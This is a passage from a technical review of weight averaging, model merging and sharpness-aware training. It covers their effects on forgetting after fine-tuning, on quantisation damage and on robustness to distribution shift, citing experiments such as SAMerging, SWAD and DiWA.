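With the same total tokens, the advantage over averaging a single run was only 0.17 points before fine-tuning. The score on code was lower, at 65.07 against 65.36. Each result before fine-tuning is for the best configuration Huang and colleagues evaluated, so selection may explain part of the difference. On a model with 2 billion weights, the advantage was 0.09 points. The larger advantage for full-length runs required several times as much training.

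A more controlled experiment gives better evidence that using different runs helps. Huang and colleagues averaged either 12 checkpoints from one run or six from each of two runs, chosen from equally many candidates in both cases. The two-run average was better at every token budget they compared. With full-length runs, the best score also rose from 68.79 with two runs to 69.08 with five, in smaller and smaller steps. The formula predicts this pattern when $V_b/N$ shrinks.

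Merging also helped more when the two runs had moved in less similar directions (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.80). This agrees with the effect of the angle in model soups, but the ten pairs come from five runs, so they aren't independent. The experiments measure benchmark scores, so they show that averaging removes more training error, but not that the model tolerates changes to its weights or inputs.

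### Flatness as a goal of merging

People can also merge models trained on different tasks to get one network that does them all, but averaging the weights often works poorly. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) reports that the properties that predict success depend heavily on the merging method, although gradient alignment (whether the models' gradients point in similar directions) helped predict success for every method tested.

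Dalili and Mahdavi (2025), in *Model Merging via Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, choose the proportions with a method called SAMerging. Let $\theta_0$ be the pretrained weights and $\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$ the change from fine-tuning on task $t$. In each layer $l$, the merged weights are

$$\theta^l = \theta_0^l + \sum_t \lambda_t^l\, \tau_t^l.$$

SAMerging adjusts the coefficients $\lambda$ so that the merged network's predictions on each task match those of the network fine-tuned for that task. This requires some unlabelled examples. It applies sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to the coefficients instead of the weights to find a flat solution.

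Dalili and Mahdavi motivate the method with a PAC-Bayes bound on the merged network's loss. The bound includes the training losses of the fine-tuned networks, the sizes of their gradients and the differences between tasks. If the tasks have the same weights $\beta_t$ in the average as in the evaluation, one of the terms for the merged network $\bar\theta$ is

$$2\sqrt{G(\bar\theta)}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \beta_t\|\theta_t - \bar\theta\|^2},$$

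where $G$ is the mean squared length of the gradient for a single example. (The formula takes each fine-tuned network as the centre of its distribution.) The term is small if the networks are close together or if the loss around the merged network is flat in the sense of having small gradients.

This kind of flatness differs from low curvature. In the earlier example with two weights, $G$ is zero at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, although the second minimum is 50 times as sharp. The bound assumes that the network's outputs are linear in its weights near $\theta_0$. It covers a weighted mean of the networks, but SAMerging's coefficients can differ between layers and needn't sum to one, so the bound motivates the method but doesn't directly cover the networks it produces.

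If the evaluation weights $\alpha_t$ differ from $\beta_t$, the bound is even less useful, because the merged network's loss under $\alpha$ appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. This leaves a bound on its loss under $\beta$.

SAMerging works well in practice. On eight image-classification tasks, the average accuracy of a small CLIP model was 66.3% with plain averaging and 87.1% with SAMerging. Training one network on all eight tasks gave 88.5%, and using a separate fine-tuned network for each task gave 90.3%.

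Most of this improvement comes from learning the coefficients rather than from SAM. In a separate comparison, SAM raised accuracy from 84.2% to 85.2% in the full method, which matches the fine-tuned networks' predictions, and from 83.5% to 84.7% with a different objective. Learning the coefficients without SAM or prediction matching had already added about 17 points to plain averaging.

Flatness may not explain even that last point, since SAM can improve a network for other reasons. Dalili and Mahdavi plotted the loss around merged networks and found a wider low-loss region with SAMerging than with AdaMerging, an earlier method that learns coefficients by making predictions more confident. But the two methods differ in their objective as well as their use of SAM, and the plots cover only the directions of two tasks' weight changes. Comparing curvature with and without SAM, for the same objective,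 would be a better test.

A merged network can also become less sensitive to its coefficients without SAM. Zhang and colleagues merged CLIP networks fine-tuned on two sets of aerial and satellite images. Higher learning rates, up to 0.00003, made the merged network's accuracy depend less on the coefficient. They had the opposite effect for networks trained without a separate pretraining task.

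## Robustness to changes in the weights

Flatness directly describes only how the loss responds to changes in the weights. As in the bowl with two weights, a small change $\Delta$ near a minimum raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, which is half the squared length of $\Delta$ times the curvature in that direction. A model's loss can therefore stay low after a change either because the change is short or because the loss is flat in that direction.

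The simplest kind of quantisation rounds each weight to a grid with spacing $s$, which gives errors with a mean square of about $s^2/12$. If the errors are independent, the loss rises by about $s^2 \operatorname{tr}(H)/24$ on average, so the trace is a natural measure of sharpness for this kind of change. Storing one bit fewer per weight roughly doubles the spacing and quadruples the increase in loss. The effect of fine-tuning is harder to predict because it follows the gradient of a new loss, which may lead along much sharper directions than a typical rounding error does.

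For large changes, the approximation can overestimate or underestimate the rise in loss. The loss $\ln(1+5w^2)$ has a curvature of 10 at its minimum, $w = 0$. At $w = 0.1$ the loss is 0.049, close to the predicted 0.05, but at $w = 1$ it is 1.8, well below the predicted 5. The loss $0.05w^2 + w^4$ has a curvature of only 0.1 at its minimum, so the predicted rise at $w = 1$ is 0.05, but the actual rise is 1.05.

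### Pretraining for flatness

Watts and colleagues tested whether pretraining language models to reach flatter minima makes them more robust to later changes. In the comparison mentioned earlier, they used either AdamW or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to pretrain models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on 4 to 192 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on computer code, two sets of mathematics problems, general instructions and texts about music.

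A model that barely moves during fine-tuning forgets little but also learns little. They therefore fine-tuned every model at many learning rates and compared forgetting among runs that had reached the same fine-tuning loss. For the 60-million-weight models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, SAM reduced forgetting by 80% on the code dataset StarCoder (the rise of 0.1 instead of 0.5 given earlier). The benefit was smallest for general instructions, probably because they are most like the pretraining text. The comparison slightly favoured AdamW, because they tuned the learning rates for AdamW and reused them for SAM.

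Watts and colleagues found that SAM models forgot less than AdamW models with equal pretraining loss. They matched the loss to check whether SAM models forget less simply because they learn more slowly, like AdamW models stopped early.

Two changes to training that take less compute also helped. For the 60-million-weight models, a peak learning rate of 0.0003 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but higher rates, up to 0.003, reduced both forgetting and the damage from 4-bit quantisation. Decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, while decaying it over the last 5% gave the least forgetting. Developers who choose these settings by pretraining loss alone may end up with a more fragile model.

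The SAM models also withstood quantisation better. In models pretrained on 24 billion tokens, 4-bit quantisation raised the loss by 0.08 with SAM and 0.14 with AdamW. At the largest token budgets, quantisation did two to three times as much damage with AdamW as with SAM. Random noise in the weights also did less damage to the SAM models. The noise in each layer was proportional to the size of that layer's weights, so the result can't come from making one layer's weights larger and the next layer's smaller.

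SAM roughly doubles the computation per step, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it only at the end of training. They took OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with each optimiser. The SAM version had a slightly lower average benchmark score, 42.9 against 43.2. But it lost 31% less of its score after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, 22% less on a second mathematics set and 35% less on general instructions. It had no advantage after fine-tuning on the music texts.

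The SAM version also lost 40% less performance after 4-bit quantisation, but most of that advantage comes from one of the ten benchmarks, the school mathematics test GSM8K.

| Average score | AdamW | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| All ten benchmarks, before quantisation | 43.2 | 42.9 |
| All ten benchmarks, after | 38.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K, before | 44.0 | 42.5 |
| GSM8K, after | 21.6 | 35.2 |
| The other nine, before | 43.1 | 43.0 |
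| The other nine, after | 40.8 | 41.2 |

The 40% figure measures both losses from the AdamW model's original score. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 17% on the other nine benchmarks. Each optimiser also had only one training run, so the size of the effect at this scale is quite uncertain.

### Whether curvature explains the effect

SAM could reduce forgetting for reasons other than flatness. Watts and colleagues checked this on 60-million-weight models fine-tuned on code. They computed $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ for the change in the weights and compared it with the actual rise in pretraining loss.

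The formula usually overestimated the rise. It was fairly accurate for models pretrained on less text and for low fine-tuning learning rates, and more accurate for SAM than for AdamW. Curvature in the direction of fine-tuning was consistently lower with SAM, and it also fell as the peak pretraining learning rate increased.

So curvature changes in the right direction to explain SAM's benefit, but it explains the size of the benefit less well. The formula is least accurate for AdamW models with long pretraining, which are the models SAM improves on most. Watts and colleagues also conclude that SAM doesn't work by shortening the fine-tuning step, but their plots compare only curvatures, not distances.

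Quantisation is a cleaner check. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights at several peak learning rates, then rounded the weights to 4 bits. In models trained at higher learning rates, rounding moved the weights further but raised the loss less. If the quadratic formula holds, the curvature in the direction of rounding must have been lower in those models. In a separate measurement, the trace of the Hessian was stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate decayed, much like the quantisation error.

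### Overtraining or learning-rate decay

In 2025, Springer and colleagues reported that pretraining a language model for longer can make it perform worse after fine-tuning, even though it performs better beforehand. They called this catastrophic overtraining. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, they attributed it to the model's growing sensitivity to changes in its weights but did not explain what causes that sensitivity.

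The AdamW models of Watts and colleagues showed the same pattern. On three of the five datasets, once the pretraining loss had fallen to about 3.43, lowering it further led to a higher pretraining loss after fine-tuning. The SAM models kept improving over the whole range tested.

However, the amount of text may not be the cause. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-weight model on different amounts of text, from 10 to 100 billion tokens, with the same peak learning rate. After the rate had decayed, the quantisation error was about the same for every amount. They argue that the learning-rate schedule caused the effect that earlier studies attributed to the amount of data.

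The same problem affects part of the evidence on forgetting. In the experiments of Watts and colleagues, the peak learning rate for the 60-million-weight models fell from 0.001 at 12 billion tokens to 0.0003 at 192 billion. The models with the most pretraining therefore also had the lowest learning rates, and either could have made them fragile. The comparison between SAM and AdamW doesn't have this problem, because both used the same rates.

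*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* also points to the learning rate. In its fine-tuning experiments on checkpoints from throughout SmolLM3's pretraining, forgetting rose suddenly at the point where the pretraining learning rate began to decay. The paper does not claim that decay causes the fragility, because the evidence is a correlation in models that others had trained.

During fine-tuning, the learning rate has the opposite effect. The same paper fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each, and compared runs that had reached the same training loss. Higher learning rates led to lower scores on six tests of general ability. A quadratic loss with one weight and a curvature of 10 suggests why. If the weight starts one unit from the minimum, a gradient step with a learning rate of 0.02 moves it by 0.2 and lowers the loss by 1.8. A step with a learning rate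 of 0.16 overshoots the minimum, moving the weight by 1.6 and lowering the loss by 3.2. The weight moves eight times as far, but the loss falls by less than twice as much.

The overshoot depends on the learning rate multiplied by the curvature, so a sharper starting point has much the same effect as a higher learning rate. In the paper's measurements on language models, later and sharper checkpoints behaved like ones fine-tuned at a higher learning rate, and their internal representations drifted further for each unit of improvement.

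### Basins in large language models

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) added random noise of increasing strength to the weights of three chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, and tested them on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests. The scores stayed nearly constant up to some noise level and then collapsed.

The 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 scored 0.88 on coding without noise and 0.86 with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.002 per weight. The score fell to 0.80 at 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. The range of harmless noise grew with model size. The smallest version, with half a billion weights, had hardly any flat region, while the 32-billion-weight version had a range nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight one.

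In the worst direction, which the researchers searched for by optimisation, every score collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

The paper states with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score of the 7-billion-weight Qwen model unchanged. The researchers drew many random directions, counted how often the score stayed exactly the same, and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval, which gives the range of true proportions compatible with the count. For example, if 100 out of 100 directions left the score unchanged, the true proportion would be at least 94.8% at this confidence level. The researchers used 100,000 samples, so the interval is very narrow.

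The test supports a claim only about typical directions. Even if 99.999% of directions are harmless, fine-tuning may follow one of the others. It is also unclear how far the region extends. The 90% figure is for noise of 0.01, but the paper's table for the same model shows an unchanged safety score only up to 0.001.

The findings on training time are also hard to reconcile with overtraining. In a small GPT-2 model, the flat region widened as pretraining went on, possibly because the noise had a fixed size and would have become weaker relative to the weights if they grew. Watts and colleagues scaled their noise to the weights and found that models trained with AdamW became more fragile with more pretraining.

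### Why pass/fail scores look flat

The flat region appears when each answer counts as either right or wrong. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and let $m$ be its score for the right one minus its score for the wrong one. It chooses correctly whenever $m$ is positive, but its loss, $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, still changes with $m$.

| Margin | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | Right |
| 1 | 0.31 | Right |
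| 0.1 | 0.64 | Right |
| −0.1 | 0.74 | Wrong |

When noise reduces a margin from 2 to 0.1, the loss rises fivefold but the pass/fail score doesn't change. The score drops sharply once many margins fall below zero.

In 2024, Peng and colleagues described a "safety basin", a region of weight space in which a model remains safe and outside which it doesn't. They found that other abilities declined gradually with noise. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) says its results differ because Peng and colleagues measured those abilities by likelihood. When the 2025 paper used likelihood, its landscape was smooth too.

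The paper argues that the flat region is more than a threshold effect, because noise often changed the wording of an answer but not its content. That is a useful observation about behaviour, but it doesn't show that the loss has low curvature. A pass/fail score can stay constant while the loss rises steeply, so the flat region isn't evidence of a flat minimum as measured by the Hessian.

### A guarantee for a noisy model

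The same paper derives a limit on how much damage fine-tuning can do. Let $p(\theta)$ be the average score of a model after Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has been added to its weights, with scores between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, then

$$p(\theta') \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(p(\theta)\big) - \frac{\|\theta'-\theta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

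where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The technique, called randomised smoothing, comes from research on adversarial inputs.

The bound works because the noise turns each model into a distribution over models. If two models are close together compared with $\sigma$, their distributions overlap almost completely, so their average scores can't differ much. This holds for any fine-tuning data, including harmful data, and however steep the original loss is.

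With $\sigma = 0.003$ and an average score of 0.9 before fine-tuning, the bound guarantees a score of 0.83 after a move of length 0.001, 0.61 after a move of 0.003, and only 0.02 after a move of 0.01. The paper lists how far several real fine-tuning runs moved the weights. One pass over Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, moved the 7-billion-weight Qwen model by 0.25 or 3.14, depending on the learning rate, and even the smallest move listed was 0.071. The bound would guarantee a score of at least 0.5 after a move of 3.14 only if the model kept its average score of 0.9 under noise about 800 times as strong.

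The guaranteed distance is tiny compared with the noise, which moves the weights a distance of about 250. The noise is spread over 7 billion directions, with about 0.003 in each, whereas the bound has to hold even if fine-tuning moves the weights entirely in the worst direction.

The guarantee also applies only to the noisy model. People would normally use the fine-tuned model without noise, which could perform unusually badly even if the average over the noisy weights is good.

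The damage from fine-tuning depends heavily on the training data, so the distance the weights move is a poor guide to what a model will forget. Moving the Qwen model's weights towards those of an official version that had been trained further was about as harmless as moving them in a random direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions did more damage over the same distance. Fine-tuning on harmful data quickly removed the model's safety behaviour but left its other abilities largely intact.

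### Noise as a stand-in for fine-tuning

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* also tries to widen the flat region, by adding fresh random noise to the weights of a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights at every training step. After 300,000 steps, the model's loss on the pretraining text was 2.97, slightly worse than the 2.94 of an ordinary AdamW model. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, its loss on the pretraining text was 3.37, better than the AdamW model's 3.49.

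In shorter runs, they compared this method with SAM and with training that adds noise to the activations. The table shows the loss on the pretraining text at the largest weight changes they tested.

| Pretraining | No change | Random noise | Fine-tuned on web text | Fine-tuned on maths | Fine-tuned on code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| SAM, large radius | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
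| Weak activation noise | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| Weight noise | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

The model trained with weight noise was the most robust to every change. The paper interprets this as support for using random noise to predict forgetting, and describes the damage from noise as an upper bound on the damage from benign fine-tuning.

The results support the weaker claim that random noise is a useful first test, but a model that passes it still has to be fine-tuned to see how much it forgets. The model trained with weak activation noise withstood random noise about as well as the SAM model did, but it forgot more than the AdamW model on all three datasets. For the AdamW model, fine-tuning did more damage than random noise about a hundred times as long as the change from fine-tuning, so the damage from noise of equal length can't be an upper bound on the damage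 from fine-tuning.

### Averages under quantisation

All these experiments change how single models are trained. For averaged models, the most direct evidence comes from Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, who quantised averaged models and compared them with the models that went into them. They measured the relative rise in loss, so an average couldn't do well merely by starting with a lower loss.

The final OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights are averages of several runs of the last training stage. When the weights were rounded to 3 bits, the averages degraded less than any individual run. The learning rate had decayed in all of these runs, so a difference in schedule can't explain the advantage. The released version of SmolLM3 combines 90% of a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers with 10% of an earlier checkpoint. It also withstood 3-bit rounding better than either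 of them.

They also trained a 160-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, averaging the last five checkpoints at intervals of 500 steps. For comparison, they let the learning rate decay from several points in the same run. The averages had a higher loss than the decayed models at full precision, but a lower loss than all of them after 3-bit rounding.

The averages started with a higher loss than the decayed models, so the reversal shows that they were more robust to rounding. But the averaged models were also trained without learning-rate decay, and a constant learning rate already limits quantisation damage. Averaging may have helped mainly by removing noise without raising the curvature as decay does. The OLMo 2 averages are better evidence that averaging itself helps.

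It is less certain why the OLMo 2 averages do better. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that averaging separate runs finds flatter regions, as their analysis indicated averaging within one run does. Alternatively, averaging may reduce unusually large weights. The rounding grid must span the range of the weights, so a narrower range would allow finer spacing and smaller rounding errors even at the same curvature. Measuring both the length of the rounding error and the curvature along it would distinguish the two explanations.

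### Averages and further training

Evidence on fine-tuning is less direct. ByteDance found that the next stage of training went about equally well from an average or from the latest checkpoint, and Trajectory Soup kept a small advantage after fine-tuning. Both results concern final scores rather than forgetting.

Zhang and Bisk (2026), in *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied forgetting in a model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. After fine-tuning on a small set of demonstrations, such models often ignore new instructions in a familiar scene and repeat the task they learned there. Zhang and Bisk fine-tuned the same model with SAM, stochastic weight averaging (SWA) or both, then gave it new instructions in familiar scenes. The table shows success rates on three sets of tests and the model's worst-direction sharpness.

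| Fine-tuning | Sharpness | LIBERO-PRO | LangGap | LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 0.022 | 35.6% | 33.2% | 48.5% |
| With SWA | 0.015 | 34.6% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| With SAM | 0.010 | 42.2% | 35.5% | 51.4% |
| With SWA and SAM | 0.012 | 43.6% | 38.2% | 53.3% |

SWA reduced sharpness by about a third, but success rates fell on two of the three sets. Adding SWA to SAM raised all three success rates, although the model became slightly sharper. The SAM results fit the idea that flatness preserves earlier abilities, but the changes in success rate from SWA don't follow sharpness closely.

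Zhang and Bisk averaged checkpoints from the fine-tuning run itself, so their experiment doesn't show whether an averaged pretrained model would forget less. To test that, one could fine-tune the averaged model and each of the models that went into it to the same loss on a new task, then compare how much their pretraining losses rise.

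## Robustness to distribution shift

Flatness directly describes only how the loss responds to changes in the weights, but averaged networks often also do better on unfamiliar inputs than the individual networks they combine. One explanation is that averaging finds flatter minima, where the loss rises less when a change in the data shifts the loss surface. Another is that the individual networks make partly independent errors on unfamiliar inputs, and averaging cancels them.

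Much of the evidence comes from DomainBed, a benchmark that contains five image collections, each divided into domains. PACS, for example, has about 10,000 images of seven kinds of object, and its domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a network on all but one of a collection's domains, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for every domain.

### The case for flatness

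*SWAD* extends the shifted-loss argument to new domains. If moving from photographs to sketches shifts the loss surface further than moving from training photographs to test photographs, flatness should matter even more. The paper supports this with a bound on the loss in a test domain $T$ after training on domains $D_1, \dots, D_I$. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

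$$L_T(\theta) < \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma} L_{\text{train}}(\theta+\Delta) + \frac{1}{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\operatorname{Div}(D_i, T) + \max_k\sqrt{\frac{v_k\ln(m/v_k)+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The first term is the training loss plus worst-direction sharpness at radius $\gamma$, as in the bound behind sharpness-aware minimisation.

The second term measures how much the inputs in the training domains differ from those in the test domain. $\operatorname{Div}$ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap.

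The third term accounts for the limited number of training examples, $m$. It comes from covering the space of weights with $N$ balls of radius $\gamma$. The VC dimension of the networks in ball $k$ is $v_k$. With $d$ weights, $N$ is about $(\text{width of the space}/\gamma)^d$. The bound also assumes that an input has the same correct label in every domain.

The bound is too loose to be informative for realistic networks. Sketches and photographs hardly overlap, so the second term is about 1 for a network trained on one and tested on the other, which is already the highest possible loss. The third term is larger still. The networks in these experiments have about 23 million weights, and PACS has fewer than 10,000 images. Even if the space of weights were only twice as wide as $\gamma$, $\ln N$ would be about 16 million and the third term about 40.

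The method, also called SWAD, is a variant of stochastic weight averaging (SWA) and doesn't minimise the bound. It averages the weights after every training step instead of once every few epochs. Averaging begins when the loss on held-out images from the training domains stops falling, and ends once that loss is 20% or 30% above its value when averaging began, which keeps overfitted weights out of the average. The table shows percentage accuracy on unseen domains, including results for sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

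| Training | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| SWA | 86.9 | 76.6 | 69.3 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 65.6 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
| SAM and SWAD | 87.1 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |

Part of the improvement comes from longer training. The SWAD runs on DomainNet took 15,000 steps, three times the benchmark's usual number, and ordinary training of that length reached 44.0% rather than 40.9%. When *SWAD* reran ordinary training on all five collections, the mean was 64.2%, which reduces SWAD's advantage from 3.6 to 2.7 points.

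Better accuracy on the training distribution doesn't fully explain SWAD's robustness to distribution shift. In one comparison on PACS, SWAD raised accuracy on new images from the training domains from 96.6% to 97.7%, and accuracy on the unseen domain from 85.3% to 87.1%. CutMix, which augments the data by pasting part of one image into another, did about as well on the training domains (97.6%) but reduced accuracy on the unseen domain to 83.8%. On ImageNet, SWAD and SWA were almost equally accurate (77.0% and 76.9%), but SWAD was more accurate on artistic renditions of the same classes (38.8% compared with 37.5%).

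SWAD seems to make networks more robust to these shifts. It also found flatter solutions. Moving the weights in random directions raised the loss more slowly around the SWAD solutions than around those of ordinary training, SWA or SAM, on both the training domains and the unseen one.

### Objections to the flatness explanation

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, object that the bound adds a flatness term to a shift term. Finding a flatter minimum lowers the bound by the same amount whether the shift is large, small or absent, and leaves the shift term unchanged. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect averaging to help more on new domains than on ordinary test data.

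Their second objection concerns SAM, which directly optimizes for flatness. They trained networks on three of the four domains of OfficeHome (clip art, product pictures and photographs of everyday objects) and tested them on the fourth, art. SAM and averaging the checkpoints of a run gave similarly low Hessian traces, but SAM was less accurate on art. Combining SAM with averaging gave the flattest networks, but they were no more accurate than those from averaging alone.

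Ramé and colleagues found that SAM raised the accuracy of a single network on art from 62.9% to 63.5%, but lowered the accuracy of an average of 20 networks from separate runs from 67.3% to 66.7%. They also found that checkpoints from a SAM run make more similar errors than checkpoints from an ordinary run, so averaging cancels less of the error. *SWAD* suggests a similar reason why combining SAM with SWAD worked poorly.

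These experiments show that flatness, at least as measured here, isn't enough to explain why averaging works. It could still contribute, but among the fine-tuned CLIP networks described earlier, the sharper ones did better on shifted photographs, which is hard to reconcile with flatness being the main cause.

### Errors that averaging can cancel

Ramé and colleagues propose an explanation based on a decomposition of the error. Take an input $x$ whose correct answer is the number $y$, and train $M$ networks with the same random recipe. Let $f_m$ be the prediction of network $m$, and $\bar f$ the expected prediction over all possible runs. The expected squared error of the ensemble is

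$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(y - \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m\Big)^2\Big] = (y-\bar f)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m\Big).$$

The variance of a sum of $M$ predictions consists of $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances. Dividing by $M^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} f_m\Big) = \frac1M\operatorname{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\operatorname{cov}.$$

This covers averaged predictions. To extend it to averaged weights, expand each network's prediction around the average $\bar\theta$:

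$$f(\theta_m) = f(\bar\theta) + \nabla f(\bar\theta)^\top(\theta_m-\bar\theta) + O(\|\theta_m-\bar\theta\|^2).$$

The differences $\theta_m - \bar\theta$ sum to zero, so the linear terms cancel when we average over the networks. The weight average and the ensemble then differ only by a term of order $\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the largest distance between any network and the average. Over the whole test domain, the expected error of the weight average is

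$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_T(\bar\theta)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\Big[\operatorname{bias}^2 + \frac1M\operatorname{var} + \frac{M-1}{M}\operatorname{cov}\Big] + O\big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]\big).$$

The bias, $y-\bar f$, is the error the runs share, and averaging doesn't change it. As networks are added, the variance term shrinks towards zero and the covariance term grows towards the full covariance. The last term, called locality, is the extra error from averaging weights instead of predictions. Keeping the networks' weights close together reduces this error, but adding more networks does not.

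If all the networks share an error of 1, and each also has an independent error with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error is $1 + 1 = 2$ for one network and $1 + 0.1 = 1.1$ for the average of ten. Adding more networks brings it closer to 1 but never below. If the individual errors instead have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten has an expected squared error of 1.55, and the limit is 1.5.

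### Shifts that raise variance and shifts that raise bias

Averaging should therefore help most when a shift mainly raises the variance. Ramé and colleagues argue that this happens under diversity shift, when the test inputs look different but each input keeps its correct label. They treat a very wide network as a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model of random functions, and assume that the training inputs have little in common with each other. The variance at a test input $x$ is then about

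$$\operatorname{var}(x) \approx K(x,x) - \frac1\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n} K(x,x_i)^2,$$

where $K$ measures how similar two inputs are from the point of view of the untrained network, and $\lambda$ is the value of $K(x_i,x_i)$ for every training input. At a training input, the two terms cancel and the runs agree. At an input unlike anything in the training set, the sum is close to zero and the variance stays at its full value. Real networks aren't infinitely wide, and two pictures of dogs do have something in common, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect and not to its size.

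Correlation shift, by contrast, changes the relation between inputs and labels. It raises the bias, because every training run learns the old relation. In ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a digit's colour is correlated with its label, and one test domain reverses this correlation. Single networks classified 10.3% of that domain correctly, and an average of 20 networks classified 10.6% correctly.

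The two kinds of shift don't correspond exactly to variance and bias, because bias also includes systematic errors on kinds of input that never occur in training. If every network trained on photographs mistakes a sketched horse for a dog, averaging won't correct the error, even though the correct label hasn't changed.

### Averaging across runs

In Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA), Ramé and colleagues fine-tune one pretrained network many times with slightly different settings and average the weights. To keep the runs close together, they first train the final classifying layer on its own and start every run from it. The table shows the mean accuracy over the five DomainBed collections.

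| Method | Accuracy on unseen domains |
|---|---|
| Best single network of 20 | 65.6% |
| Average within one run | 67.1% |
| Ensemble of 20 networks | 67.2% |
| DiWA, 20 networks | 67.6% |
| DiWA, 60 networks | 68.0% |

Averaging within a single run provides 1.5 points of the improvement, and using 20 separate runs adds only 0.5. Measurements on OfficeHome support the role of diversity more directly. Averaging helped more when the networks made errors on different images, and this relation became steeper with more networks, as the factor $(M-1)/M$ predicts.

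The locality term also has visible effects. Ramé and colleagues averaged 20 networks on the art domain of OfficeHome under different conditions.

| Networks | Averaged weights | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Same starting classifier, similar settings | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Different starting classifiers, similar settings | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Same starting classifier, very different settings | 56.6% | 64.3% |

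Different starting classifiers improved the ensemble, because the networks were more diverse, but made the weight average worse. The first row is harder to explain, because weight averaging did better than the ensemble and the decomposition treats the difference between the two methods only as an unspecified error. Model soups also did better than ensembles on shifted versions of ImageNet.

### Different spurious features

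Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation based on spurious features in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. These features predict the label in training but not elsewhere, like the grass behind most pictures of cows. Many researchers try to make networks ignore them. Lin and colleagues argue that relying on many different spurious features also helps, because each then has less influence.

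In one example, the training pictures show black dogs on floors, dotted cows on grass and brown camels on sand. One network learns to use the animal's shape and the background, and another learns to use the animal's shape and fur. Both are then given a picture of a brown dog on grass.

| Network | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
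| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When Lin and colleagues averaged a pretrained CLIP model with a fine-tuned one, they found many real cases in which both models were wrong but their average was right.

They also analyse a case with three classes in which every feature counts as one vote. Each network uses two reliable features and three spurious ones, and the two networks share no features. Suppose that under a strong shift, each spurious feature has a 30% chance of pointing to each of the two wrong classes. Ignoring ties, a single network fails only if all three of its spurious features point to the same wrong class, which happens 5.4% of the time. The average has four reliable features, so it fails only if at least five of its six spurious features point to the same wrong class, which happens 2.2% of the time.

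To test the idea, Lin and colleagues added 32 coloured patches to images of digits. In training, the colour of every patch matched the digit. In one test where the link between colour and digit was much weaker, two networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and an ensemble of their predictions scored 78.6%. When the images had only one coloured patch, both networks learned to use it and the ensemble gained little.

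This is consistent with the failure of averaging on ColoredMNIST, because averaging reduces variance but not bias. A spurious feature that every run uses adds to the bias, whereas much of the error from spurious features that differ between runs is variance.

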